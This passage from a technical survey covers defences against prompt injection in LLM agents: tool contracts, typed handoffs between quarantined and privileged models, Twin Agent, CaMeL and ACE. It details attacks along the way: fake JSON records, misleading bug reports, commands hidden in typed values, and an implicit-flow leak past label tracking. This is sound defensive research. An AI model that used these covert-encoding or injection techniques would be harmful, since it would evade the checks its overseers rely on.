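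A postcondition can only fail after the call has taken effect. If a pull request turns out to contain the wrong commit, the orchestrator can close it and stop the run, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Irreversible actions therefore need strong preconditions or a person's approval.

Checks on single calls also miss actions that must follow a call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that a policy without temporal operators can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calendar agent that has to email every participant after it moves a meeting. They sort rules by the kind of action covered: those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those a user has to confirm.

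In Doshi and colleagues' example, private information can also leak without an attacker. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. A rule against emailing private event details to people who aren't attending that event would prevent this. The researchers checked their rules on a formal model of such an agent, using a program that explores every possible run up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This is evidence that the rules are consistent and allow useful work, but the researchers had not yet enforced them on a working agent.

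### Declared side effects

A tool may do more than its arguments suggest. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described only as writing content to a file. Its code also sends the operation's name and the content's size to a metrics service. Someone working on a secret project might object, but checking the file path and content can't detect this.

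A contract can include a tool's possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. The Model Context Protocol offers only optional hints about these effects. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels, with each tool declaring at least whether it reads, writes or executes, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. An orchestrator could then refuse any call that sends private data to a tool that writes to an outside service. The labels are only claims by whoever runs the server, so they work best for tools that an organisation built itself or bought from a vendor it trusts.

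Adam and colleagues want to replace the claim with an analysis of the tool's code. A program examines every path through the code and summarizes its possible effects, and the agent's software compares the summary with the user's policy before each call. The analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but not which ones, because the file path is often known only when the tool is called. On its own, the analysis would have to reject the file-writing tool even if every write were harmless.

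One proposal is for the tool's developer to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives the policy for that particular call. The analysis then only has to confirm that the developer used the sandboxes everywhere and didn't alter the policy before it reaches them. A prototype found unprotected effects in one real tool server. The full scheme also needs proof that a remote server is running the analysed code.

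### Permissions for one task

A permanent contract has to allow everything the agent might ever need. To handle report 212, the agent only needs to read that report, edit files, run the tests and open one pull request.

Relying on the model to observe these limits works badly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% of the time against agents that made a plan first. The more capable models tended to do worse because they followed complex instructions better, including the attacker's.

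*Progent* (2025) describes a system that enforces such limits outside the model. A policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, plus a fallback for blocked calls. For instance, a rule could allow the tracker tool only when the report number is 212. Writing a policy by hand for each request would be tedious, so a language model can write it from the user's request, and ordinary code then enforces it. With policies written this way, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Utility on both benchmarks stayed close to its level without the defence.

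Rules on arguments do better than AgentDojo's filter on whole tools, which can't help when the user and the attacker need the same tool. A rule on arguments can allow the email tool but limit it to one address.

Most of the failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool for the same task. *Progent* suggests that even a person would struggle to tell the two tools apart without knowing which tools to trust.

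If a model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, text in a bug report can't influence the policy. But an agent sometimes discovers what it needs only by reading, so Progent allows updates during a run. It prompts a model once to decide whether the policy needs to change and a second time to make the change, so an attacker has to defeat both steps. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the defence then depends again on a model ignoring hostile instructions in tool results. It also notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, even with Progent's tools for checking types and overlapping conditions.

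*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checks reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero with a Gemma model and from 44.1% to zero with a Llama model. Across all four settings, AgentDojo's scoring caught only three cases in which a malicious call that changed something got past the checks, one with Gemma and two with Llama, all on travel tasks. In two of them, the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause it was compiled from. In the third, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid.

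AgentDojo's scoring did not count some other harm. Attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before, because the policy permitted known payees. In nine workspace cases, the agent deleted things on an attacker's instructions. A rule can block only the actions that its author can distinguish from legitimate ones, and an attacker can still use any action the rule allows.

### Taking the tools away from the planner

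Wang and colleagues go further and give the planner no tools at all. Their intent contracts work as follows:

1. The planner describes one step. It writes a goal of at most 100 words that names the objects and the change, quotes the user's words that justify the step, and lists the network hosts and file locations it needs. It may not write the command itself.
2. Ordinary code checks that the quotation really appears in the user's messages and that the requested scope stays within the operator's limits.
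3. A smaller, trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages. It writes at most one tool call and carries out only the part that the user authorised.
4. The result goes to the planner. The trusted model sees only the size of the output and a code for success or failure, so hostile text in the output can't reach it directly.

Only part of this is a typed contract in the strict sense, because code checks the quotation and the scope, but a model judges whether the user authorised the goal. Hostile text can also affect what the planner writes in its next contract.

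Wang and colleagues compared the design with two kinds of reviewer that approve or reject the planner's own commands. They used 96 ambiguous requests from AmPermBench, a benchmark of server-administration tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. All the models were cooperative, and none were attacked. Many runs stalled because the requests used a term that didn't appear on the simulated servers, so the researchers ran them again with the term explained.

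| Arrangement | Safely completed, original / explained | Unauthorised action, original / explained | Median time, original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with tools | 9 / 21 | 15 / 14 | 25.4 s |
| Reviewer sees the command | 10 / 32 | 10 / 25 | 81.9 s |
| Reviewer also sees the planner's stated intent | 7 / 19 | 2 / 18 | 95.5 s |
| Intent contracts | 12 / 35 | 10 / 29 | 178.8 s |

The counts are out of 96. Intent contracts completed the most tasks but took about seven times as long as the planner alone, and they didn't reduce unauthorised actions. On the explained requests, each arrangement that made changes altered a wrong object in 40% to 49% of the runs where it changed something. The arrangements differed mainly in how often they acted.

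All the errors on the explained requests came from phrases that covered a range of objects, such as a user's old jobs within a range of ticket numbers. The planner decided which jobs the phrase meant, and the trusted model had no access to the servers to check that choice. Adding an instruction to decline when unsure made almost no difference. When the user gave exact identifiers, no arrangement changed a wrong object. A system that confirmed the exact objects with the user before acting might therefore avoid many of these mistakes, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

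The contracts did better when the planner added work nobody had asked for. The researchers inserted an extra request into the planner's copy of the user's message but left the trusted model's copy unchanged. With intent contracts, the system completed the real task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for the reviewer that saw the stated intent. The reviewer could only reject a whole command, while the trusted model could carry out the authorised part. Neither system did the extra work. The code also rejected all 39 intent contracts that quoted the inserted sentence.

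Intent contracts also leave a better record. On the original requests, the goals written before each change named all 56 objects that changed, including the wrong ones, so an auditor could find the errors by comparing the contracts with the user's words. But a planner controlled by an attacker could quote the maintainer's genuine request to fix a crash and attach it to a harmful goal. Wang and colleagues did not test malicious planners, so their results don't show how well the design resists prompt injection.

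### Narrow tools and flexible agents

One objection to typed contracts is that people use agents to handle tasks nobody planned for. A shell lets the bug-fixing agent install an unusual compiler or write a short script to search the logs. If every action needs a tool with a narrow type, somebody has to foresee every action, and the agent starts to resemble ordinary software.

The objection is a strong argument against restricting everything. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, as soon as they get in the way. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* warns that even planning first can make an agent less able to handle surprises.

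But a designer needs narrow tools only where a call can do damage outside the worker. Pasquini and colleagues illustrate this with nmap, a network scanner that needs low-level network access. They would give the agent a general shell in an unprivileged worker and put nmap in a separate container. A small interface would let the agent choose common scanning options but not the one that runs scripts, because an attacker could use that option to run code with nmap's privileges. Most of the agent's tools need no special privileges, so most of its work would stay as flexible. The bug-fixing agent could likewise run any command on its copy of the repository and use a strict tool only to open the pull request.

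The strongest measured support for this reply comes from Progent, whose rules on tool arguments blocked most attacks with little loss of utility. But benchmark tasks are short and their designers chose the tools in advance, so they are weak evidence about long jobs in which the agent discovers halfway through that it needs a permission nobody gave it. The agent then has to ask the user, and users who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of autonomy in return for guarantees. They focus on agents built for a single kind of task because they find it hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything.

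## Typed results: what untrusted data may tell the planner

A contract on tool calls limits what the planner can do, but the planner in the bug-fixing example still reads all of report 212, which a stranger wrote. The stranger can therefore influence every call the contract permits. A designer can reduce that influence by also restricting which facts from the report reach the planner.

### The dual-model pattern

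Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model may choose actions, so it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, so it has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller and which would be part of the orchestrator, passes messages between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

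1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and keeps its text out of the privileged model's context.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

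The privileged model sees only variable names, which stand for text it can't read. An injection in the email may take over the quarantined model, but that model can't send or delete anything. Its summary is as untrustworthy as the email, because an injected instruction can make the model repeat that instruction in its output. The user also reads the summary, so an attacker can try to deceive the user instead. Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it complicates the software. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

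The pattern suits summaries because the privileged model never needs the email's contents. To fix a crash, however, it needs details from the bug report. If its only information is that `$VAR1` holds a bug report, it has no basis for choosing which of perhaps thousands of files to open. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that uses each project's tests to judge a fix. An undefended agent with GPT-5.2 solved 61.2% of them, but the agent solved none when the quarantined model read the report and could pass nothing on.

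### Which types may cross

Willison allowed one exception to his rule. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of those categories and pass it on. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed a similar idea into a general design. They let four types of data pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one:

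- integers;
- floating-point numbers, such as 4.5;
- booleans, which are either true or false;
- enums, which are choices from a finite list of strings that the designer has vetted.

Free text may not cross. A designer can combine the permitted types into objects and short arrays, and the resulting set of typed fields is called a handoff. The design then works in four steps:

1. Before any run, the designer works out which facts the privileged model needs and defines a field for each.
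2. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields. Constrained decoding keeps its output within the schema.
3. The orchestrator checks the handoff and gives it to the privileged model. Any free text that the task still needs stays in an opaque variable.
4. The privileged model chooses its actions from the user's request and the handoff.

If the handoff is empty, this is Willison's pattern. Jacob and colleagues don't restrict what the privileged model sends to the quarantined one, since the quarantined model can't act on it. That is reasonable as long as the quarantined model's free text stays inside the system. If the orchestrator later emails that text to an outsider, the quarantined model could leak a secret by hiding it in the text.

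### A handoff for bug reports

For bug fixing, the quarantined model reads the report and explores its own copy of the repository, where it can run commands without affecting the copy used for the final fix. It then describes the bug in a handoff like this one:

```json
{
  "bug_category": "uncaught exception",
  "fix_scope": "small localized fix",
  "code_regions": [
    {
      "file_index": 418,
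      "role": "region suspected to contain the bug",
      "start_line": 88,
      "end_line": 97
    }
  ]
}
```

Jacob and colleagues define 52 bug categories, three sizes of fix and eight roles for a region of code. The file index is a position in a sorted list of the repository's files. The orchestrator replaces the index with the file's path, so the quarantined model never writes a path.

A second model, which hasn't seen the report, reads the handoff, explores a clean copy of the repository and writes three plans for the fix. A quarantined judge then compares the plans. It can read the report, the end of the first model's reasoning and that model's attempted fix, but it returns only the number of the best plan. Finally, the privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan and writes the fix in another clean copy.

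The plans are free text, but the model that wrote them received only typed values from the report. An attacker who controls the judge can therefore make it pick the worst of the three plans but can't add another.

### Results in three case studies

Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three tasks in which the agent has to act on what untrusted text says.

The shopping agent buys a product on WebShop, a simulated store, and the attacker writes one of the product's reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The researchers ran each of 500 shopping requests five times.

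The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and the attacker is the person it is emailing. The quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots. A description of the meeting is stored in an opaque variable, which the orchestrator copies into the calendar. The test used 100 pairs of simulated people.

The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. At the end of each report, the attacker added a request for an unrelated file in the repository.

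| Case study | Model | Utility without / with the defence | Attack success rate without / with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0.0% |

Performance on the first two tasks did not drop because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in real bug reports, which is plausible because a report may explain what the program should have done, and the handoff has no field for that. They also point out that the agent's 45.0% is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved without a defence, but an operator deciding whether to adopt the design would compare that score with the same model's undefended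 score.

The design also takes work to set up. The researchers tested versions of the bug-fixing handoff on a separate set of 52 tasks before choosing one, and a new kind of task needs a new handoff.

The zeros in the last column are convincing for the attacks tested, because the privileged model never received the attacker's words. But "attack success rate" measures less than its name might suggest. In the calendar test, for example, an attack succeeded only if an outgoing email contained a marker phrase from the user's private event descriptions. An outsider can still learn which hours the user has free by repeatedly rejecting the proposed times.

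### How much a handoff can carry

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't convey an instruction because an instruction needs some free text. It is possible to test this claim by counting how many different messages a handoff allows. If there are N possible messages, then choosing one conveys at most

C = log₂ N bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this formula to limit what a hostile model can leak through a typed boundary. When a message has several independent fields, the numbers of permitted values multiply, so the bits add up. Take a repository with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, and a handoff with four roles:

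| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| File index | 2,000 | 10.97 bits |
| Start line | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| End line | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| Role | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| One code region | 8,000,000,000 | 32.90 bits |

One code region carries about 33 bits, and five carry just under 165. The eight roles in the actual design would add one bit per region. The bug category and the size of the fix would add about seven bits to the whole handoff.

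An alphabet of 32 symbols needs five bits per character, so 165 bits can hold about 32 characters, enough for a short shell command. The claim that these types cannot represent an instruction is therefore too strong. An attacker who controls the quarantined model could choose five code regions that together encode a command.

The privileged model would still have to decode a message hidden in the typed values, whereas it can read an injection in ordinary English directly. It receives five file paths with line numbers, and nothing in its context mentions a code. The safety of a typed handoff therefore depends partly on how few messages it allows and partly on the privileged model treating the values as what the schema calls them. The latter is an assumption about the model's behaviour, and it becomes less safe as the number of possible messages grows.

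The design's integer type covers every whole number, so a single integer can carry a long message. A 400-digit number can carry about 1,329 bits, enough for 166 characters at eight bits each. A line number never needs 400 digits, so the schema should give every integer a minimum and a maximum. It should also restrict floating-point values. A product rating in the usual 64-bit format can carry nearly 64 bits, while a choice among the eleven half-star ratings from 0 to 5 carries about 3.5.

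Long arrays have the same effect. A list of numbers can spell out words in standard character codes, which language models can readily decode. Jacob and colleagues mention such decoding attacks and call for a small upper limit on array length. In both the calendar and the bug-fixing designs, the quarantined model sets the length, so anyone copying the schemas should write the limit into them.

In the calendar example, a few extra rules limit how much information the list of free slots can carry. A week of nine-hour days has 63 one-hour slots, so each entry carries about six bits. If the list can repeat slots and has no maximum length, it can carry any message. The orchestrator can limit it to 63 bits by removing repeats and sorting the list, which leaves only whether each slot is included.

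A designer can often reduce capacity further without losing useful information. If the bug-fixing handoff named one of 20 functions in a file instead of two line numbers, one region would carry about 17 bits instead of 33. The formula applies to each message, so a privileged model that can ask for ten handoffs gives the attacker ten times the capacity over the whole run.

The amount of information a value can hold is a poor guide to the harm it can do, though. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types by how much information they can hold and suggests that a security policy could accept a boolean taken from untrusted text, because the text's influence is then limited to one bit. That seems fine for choosing which of two reports to read first. But if the boolean records whether a supplier has delivered the goods, and the agent pays the invoice when it is true, an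 attacker who controls the text can trigger a fraudulent payment with that one bit.

### How text gets back in

A schema can exclude free text from every field and the surrounding software can still let it through.

Error messages can easily carry untrusted text to the privileged model. If the quarantined model returns something invalid, a typical validation library produces an error that quotes the invalid value. Passing that error on, as agent software does with tool errors, would expose the privileged model to the attacker's words. The orchestrator should replace the message with a code from a fixed list, such as "invalid output" or "timed out". *SPA* (2026), which also keeps its quarantined model away from tools, instructs that model to report failure through a value in the schema when it can't complete a step, and to add no commentary.

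Field names can carry text too. If a schema permits extra fields, the quarantined model can invent a field whose name is a sentence. Enum values can also carry text if software builds the list of choices during the run. For example, a list of the tracker's issue labels or a shop's product titles contains unvetted text typed by strangers.

Identifiers are harder to handle because programmers need them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests a way for a coding agent to use documentation from strangers. A quarantined model would convert it into a formal description of the available functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), discussing the paper under the same title, doubts that this is safe and invents a 29-character method name that reads as an order to delete files for compliance reasons. It would be safer to refer to each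 method by number and have the orchestrator insert the real name only when it writes the final code.

The file paths in the bug-fixing design are also identifiers. They come from the maintainer's repository, which Jacob and colleagues treat as trusted. The privileged model also reads the repository's code, comments and test output. The handoff protects only against text in the bug report, so a hostile comment in a file contributed by an outsider, or in a library copied into the project, reaches the privileged model directly.

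In the calendar agent, untrusted text can similarly reach the privileged model during a later request. The orchestrator copies the outsider's description of the meeting into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model. But that model can read the calendar, so it may read the description the next time the user asks for a meeting. Giving the model only the times of existing events would prevent this.

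### Free text in a JSON wrapper

Typed handoffs usually take the form of JSON, but the format may not be what makes them safe. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) of TrendAI Lab tested the JSON format and the separation of models independently, using the open-source agent platform OpenClaw.

The attacks came from a public competition in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. From 461,640 submissions, the researchers extracted 22,899 different attacks that had worked. Of these, 649 (2.83%) also worked on a single OpenClaw agent with GPT-5 mini, and the researchers then tried those 649 on three defended versions.

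In the two-agent versions, a reader agent receives the emails and can only store a summary, while an actor agent receives the summary and can send email. In the JSON versions, the summary has four fields: sender, subject, body summary and action items.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON formatting | 92 | 14.18% |
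| Two agents, summary in any form | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON formatting | 0 | 0% |

Most of the protection came from separating the agents. With JSON alone, the agent that read the hostile email could also send email, so formatting its summary as JSON did not stop a persuasive attack. The attack success rate was highest, at 28.3%, when the attacker wanted the agent to send out confidential budget figures.

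Unlike the zeros in the type-directed design, the 0% depended on the actor not acting on the injections that reached it. The body summary and the action items are free text, and Cheng and Tsao found that the injection leaked into 63.7% of the summaries in their full system. A program searched each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but it only recorded what it found.

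The competition's participants wrote their emails for a single agent, so they had no reason to make the text survive a summary. An attacker who knows about the second agent can tell the reading model to copy a message word for word. Hu and colleagues tried this on a similar design, and the reading model complied every time. The way the 649 attacks were selected guaranteed the undefended agent's 100%, and it also favours the defences somewhat. Language models vary between runs, so some of the attacks might have failed on a second attempt even with no defence.

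*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of putting free text in JSON, called agent data injection. In a JSON record of an email, quotation marks and braces separate the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, from the body, which the sender writes. Suppose the body contains text that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a different sender. A conventional parser still reads the record correctly, because the software escapes the quotation marks inside the body to show that they are ordinary characters. A language model may still take the escaped quotation marks for structure and treat the text as a second email from somebody the user trusts.

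In tests on six models, such attacks on JSON data succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. They succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against agents whose defences had cut the success rate of injected instructions to 0.7% or less. Those defences look for data disguised as instructions, but these attacks disguise the attacker's data as trusted data. Choi and colleagues also used the method on real coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agent mistook a stranger's comment on a GitHub issue for a maintainer's and ran the commands in it.

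A bounded integer or an enum can't hold a fake record. The attack also suggests that the quarantined model shouldn't supply any fact in the handoff that ordinary software can look up. For example, the issue tracker records who wrote each comment, so the orchestrator can set a field such as `author_is_maintainer` from the tracker's data.

### Short hints in place of typed fields

Because typed fields limited the bug-fixing agent so much, Hu and colleagues tried a compromise. Twin Agent, published in July 2026, lets free text pass between two nearly identical agents but keeps it very short. The Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't change anything, while the Safe Agent edits the repository without seeing the report.

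Before each action the Safe Agent takes, the Explore Agent reviews everything the Safe Agent has seen and done to determine whether it is missing a fact from the report. If so, the Explore Agent writes a hint of up to 100 characters. Another prompted model, the detector, blocks hints that look like injections. The Safe Agent is also instructed to treat hints as background information and never as commands.

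Hints can be short because the two agents share most of their context. A typed handoff has to describe the whole bug at once, but a hint only needs to help with the next step. Hu and colleagues also argue that attacks on the latest models tend to need long texts, so limiting the length of hints hurts the attacker more than the user.

With GPT-5.2, Twin Agent solved 62.5% of the 232 debugging tasks, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent, and reduced the attack success rate from 97.0% to zero. The type-directed design had lost 23 percentage points with the same model, but on a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark. Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the undefended agent.

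Results elsewhere were more mixed. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 200 characters, overall utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9% and attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. But utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On 60 tasks from DTap, 3.3% of attacks still succeeded.

Those attacks were fixed, but Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the design. An automated search first wrote hints intended to get past the detector and mislead the Safe Agent. The attacker's bug report then told the Explore Agent to copy such a hint exactly, which it always did. At least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's goal in 11 runs (4.7% of the total). When the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. The defence's failures therefore look partly random, so an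 attacker who can file the same report repeatedly could still succeed.

A hint of 100 printable characters can carry about 657 bits, four times as much as a typed handoff of five code regions. The Safe Agent may receive a hint at every step and can read it directly. Twin Agent depends on the Safe Agent and the detector resisting short attacks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee. Raising the limit from 50 towards 200 characters made the agent more useful and easier to attack.

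The maintainer's choice depends on what the agent can do without review. If a person examines every pull request, the maintainer may reasonably accept a 4.7% failure rate against a determined attacker in order to fix more bugs. An agent that can merge its own changes or access secrets needs the stricter design.

### False values of the right type

In one of Twin Agent's failures, the hint contained no command, only a false claim that a file failed to load because a particular string was missing from the end. The Safe Agent looked into it and eventually added the string.

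A typed handoff can also carry false statements. The quarantined model might name the wrong file, call a correct function faulty or score a terrible product 10 out of 10, and every value would fit the schema. Jacob and colleagues exclude this from their threat model. They define prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task, and a misled agent is still working on its task. The distinction makes sense for stating a guarantee but matters much less to a maintainer whose program is damaged. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work, for instance through the arguments of its tool calls, even when the agent follows no outside instructions.

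Believable false bug reports often mislead agents that read them in full. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote 150 real bug reports to add a plausible requirement that would introduce a security hole, using five kinds of hole to produce 750 reports. Across three models, an average of 51.7% of these reports led to a patch that passed the project's tests and contained the hole. The researchers had kept only reports that worked on a trial agent, which probably raises the figure. Screening didn't help much. Language models judging the reports were right 62.3% of the time, and a combination of checks on reports and patches reached 65.9%.

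A typed handoff would probably stop most of these attacks, though nobody in these studies tested it. The rewritten reports ask for a new helper function that does something dangerous, such as running a command from an outside source. The bug-fixing handoff has no field for requesting a function or describing what it should do.

Attacks that only need to point at existing code are more worrying. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) tested 14 reports designed to make an agent undo an earlier security fix, and 13 succeeded. Suppose the earlier fix added a check that rejects certain inputs. A handoff could give the location of that check, the role "region suspected to contain the bug" and the category "incorrect conditional logic or predicate". The privileged model might then loosen the check to fix the supposed bug. The attacker would need only a few dozen bits and no secret encoding.

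The orchestrator can check some values against facts it obtains itself. It can confirm that a file exists and that the line numbers fall within it, but no such check can establish that the code on those lines is wrong. Combining sources can also help. Because the shopping agent uses medians, one dishonest review among many barely changes the score, though an attacker who writes most of the reviews controls it. Combining sources doesn't help with most bug reports, which have a single author.

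The maintainer could also require evidence, such as a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. This rules out some mistaken reports, but an attacker can write a test that treats the security check as the fault. The project's existing tests would catch the change only if one of them covers the earlier fix. A person could therefore review handoffs that point to login, permission or input-checking code, along with the original report, before the agent edits anything.

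## Plans as typed programs with tracked data

A contract on a single tool call can limit what the call contains, but it can't show where the contents came from. Suppose the bug-fixing agent reads a configuration file that holds a password and later posts a comment on the public issue tracker. The agent has permission for both calls and a comment is free text, so checking each call separately wouldn't catch the password being copied from the file into the comment.

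To trace that path, the orchestrator needs the whole plan. The planner can provide it by writing a short program whose steps are tool calls. A checker can then analyse the program before it runs, or an interpreter can run it line by line and stop when a line would break the policy. Variables in the program connect the line that reads the file to the line that posts the comment. In an ordinary agent loop, data passes between these steps through the model's context, where other software can't track it.

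### Information-flow labels

An information-flow label is a mark on a value that records where it came from and where it may go. Denning set out the theory for ordinary programs in 1976. In the following example, the maintainer wants to tell colleagues which version of an outside library to install, and the policy allows only trusted data in messages to them:

```
page    = read_web_page("library release notes")   # untrusted
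version = extract(page, "latest version")          # untrusted
text    = "Please install version " + version      # untrusted
send_message("release-team", text)                 # refused
```

The interpreter labels `page` untrusted because a stranger may have written it. The next two lines pass the label on, since anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted, even if the planner supplied most of the words. On the last line, the interpreter compares the label on `text` with the policy and blocks the call. It never examines the wording, so it blocks even a persuasive injection, but it also blocks a harmless version number.

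Each value is labelled T if it is trusted or U if it is untrusted. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and T ⊑ U. The result of combining two values is labelled with the join of their labels, written ⊔, and T ⊔ U = U. A secrecy label can instead be the set of people allowed to read a value, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. If the maintainer and the release team may read one file, and the maintainer and the security team may read another, only the maintainer may read text that draws on both.

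A tool call has a label ℓ for the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. The policy sets a ceiling for each of these, and the call runs only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider two policies sufficient for most practical cases. The first requires the decision to call a tool, and the values of any arguments that matter, to be trusted. The second lets an agent send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. A tool that sends data needs to meet only one of these conditions. The user can therefore ask the agent to share something private, but an injection can't make it send private data to an outsider.

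Separate labels for the decision and the arguments also allow a less strict rule for the four-line program. A developer could accept untrusted text in the message but still require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient. The web page's author could then put a false version number in the message but couldn't change who receives it.

### CaMeL: the program comes before the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, combines labels with the dual-model pattern. It works as follows:

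1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program. It has not yet seen any untrusted data.
2. A custom Python interpreter runs the program and stores the tool results in variables, which the privileged model can't read.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value.
4. Every value carries a record of its sources. The interpreter checks these records against the policy at each tool call and blocks any call that breaks it.

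If the maintainer's four-line program ran this way, an injection on the web page could change the value of `version` but couldn't add a fifth line, because the privileged model would have finished writing the program before anything fetched the page. Separating the models provides that protection, and the labels control where the false value can go.

Tracking has to cover decisions as well as values. If a program sends a fixed message only when an account balance is above some threshold, the message reveals something about the balance. CaMeL handles this simple case by treating everything inside the conditional as secret, so it refuses to send the message. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that a slightly longer program gets around the check. Their example is a version of a problem that researchers have known about for decades,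 and it works roughly like this:

```
rich = True
other = True
if balance > threshold: other = False
if other: rich = False
if rich: send_message(outsider, "rich")
```

When the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `other` to false and the program skips the assignment on the fourth line. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. `rich` therefore still counts as public even though its value reveals whether the balance is high, so the message goes out.

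Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that retries after a blocked run. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Nothing tracks the loop, and enough attempts could reveal the entire secret.

A stranger who submits a bug report would have trouble exploiting either leak, because CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without reading the report, and a planner that is working properly has no reason to write those five lines. The leaks matter more if hostile text gets into the user's own request or the planner makes a strange mistake. They also show how easy it is to miss a path that data can take. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work.

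### ACE: planning without knowing the tools

CaMeL is designed for trusted tools and defends against the data they return. ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) also defends against hostile tools. Li, Mallick and colleagues presented *ACE* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They began by attacking IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own isolated environment.

IsolateGPT has a planner that reads the tools' descriptions and chooses the relevant ones. Another model, the execution manager, then calls them one at a time and reads each result before deciding what to do next. In the attacks, a user wants to compare taxi fares from two tools, a benign one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide.

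- In planner manipulation, QuickRide's description tells the planner to leave MetroHail out. The user sees only QuickRide's fare and never learns that there was a choice.
- In execution flow disruption, QuickRide returns a warning that criminals are using all fare calculators. The manager stops before it calls MetroHail and reports a vague technical error.
- In execution manager hijack, QuickRide's result tells the manager to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the manager does.

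The isolated environments did not prevent any of this because the attacks travelled through text that the models read. Li and colleagues therefore keep both the descriptions and the results away from the model that decides the plan:

1. An abstract planner reads the user's request and, if the operator provides one, a trusted summary of the setting. It invents the tools it would like to have, giving each a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs, and writes a program that uses them. To summarise a document, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.
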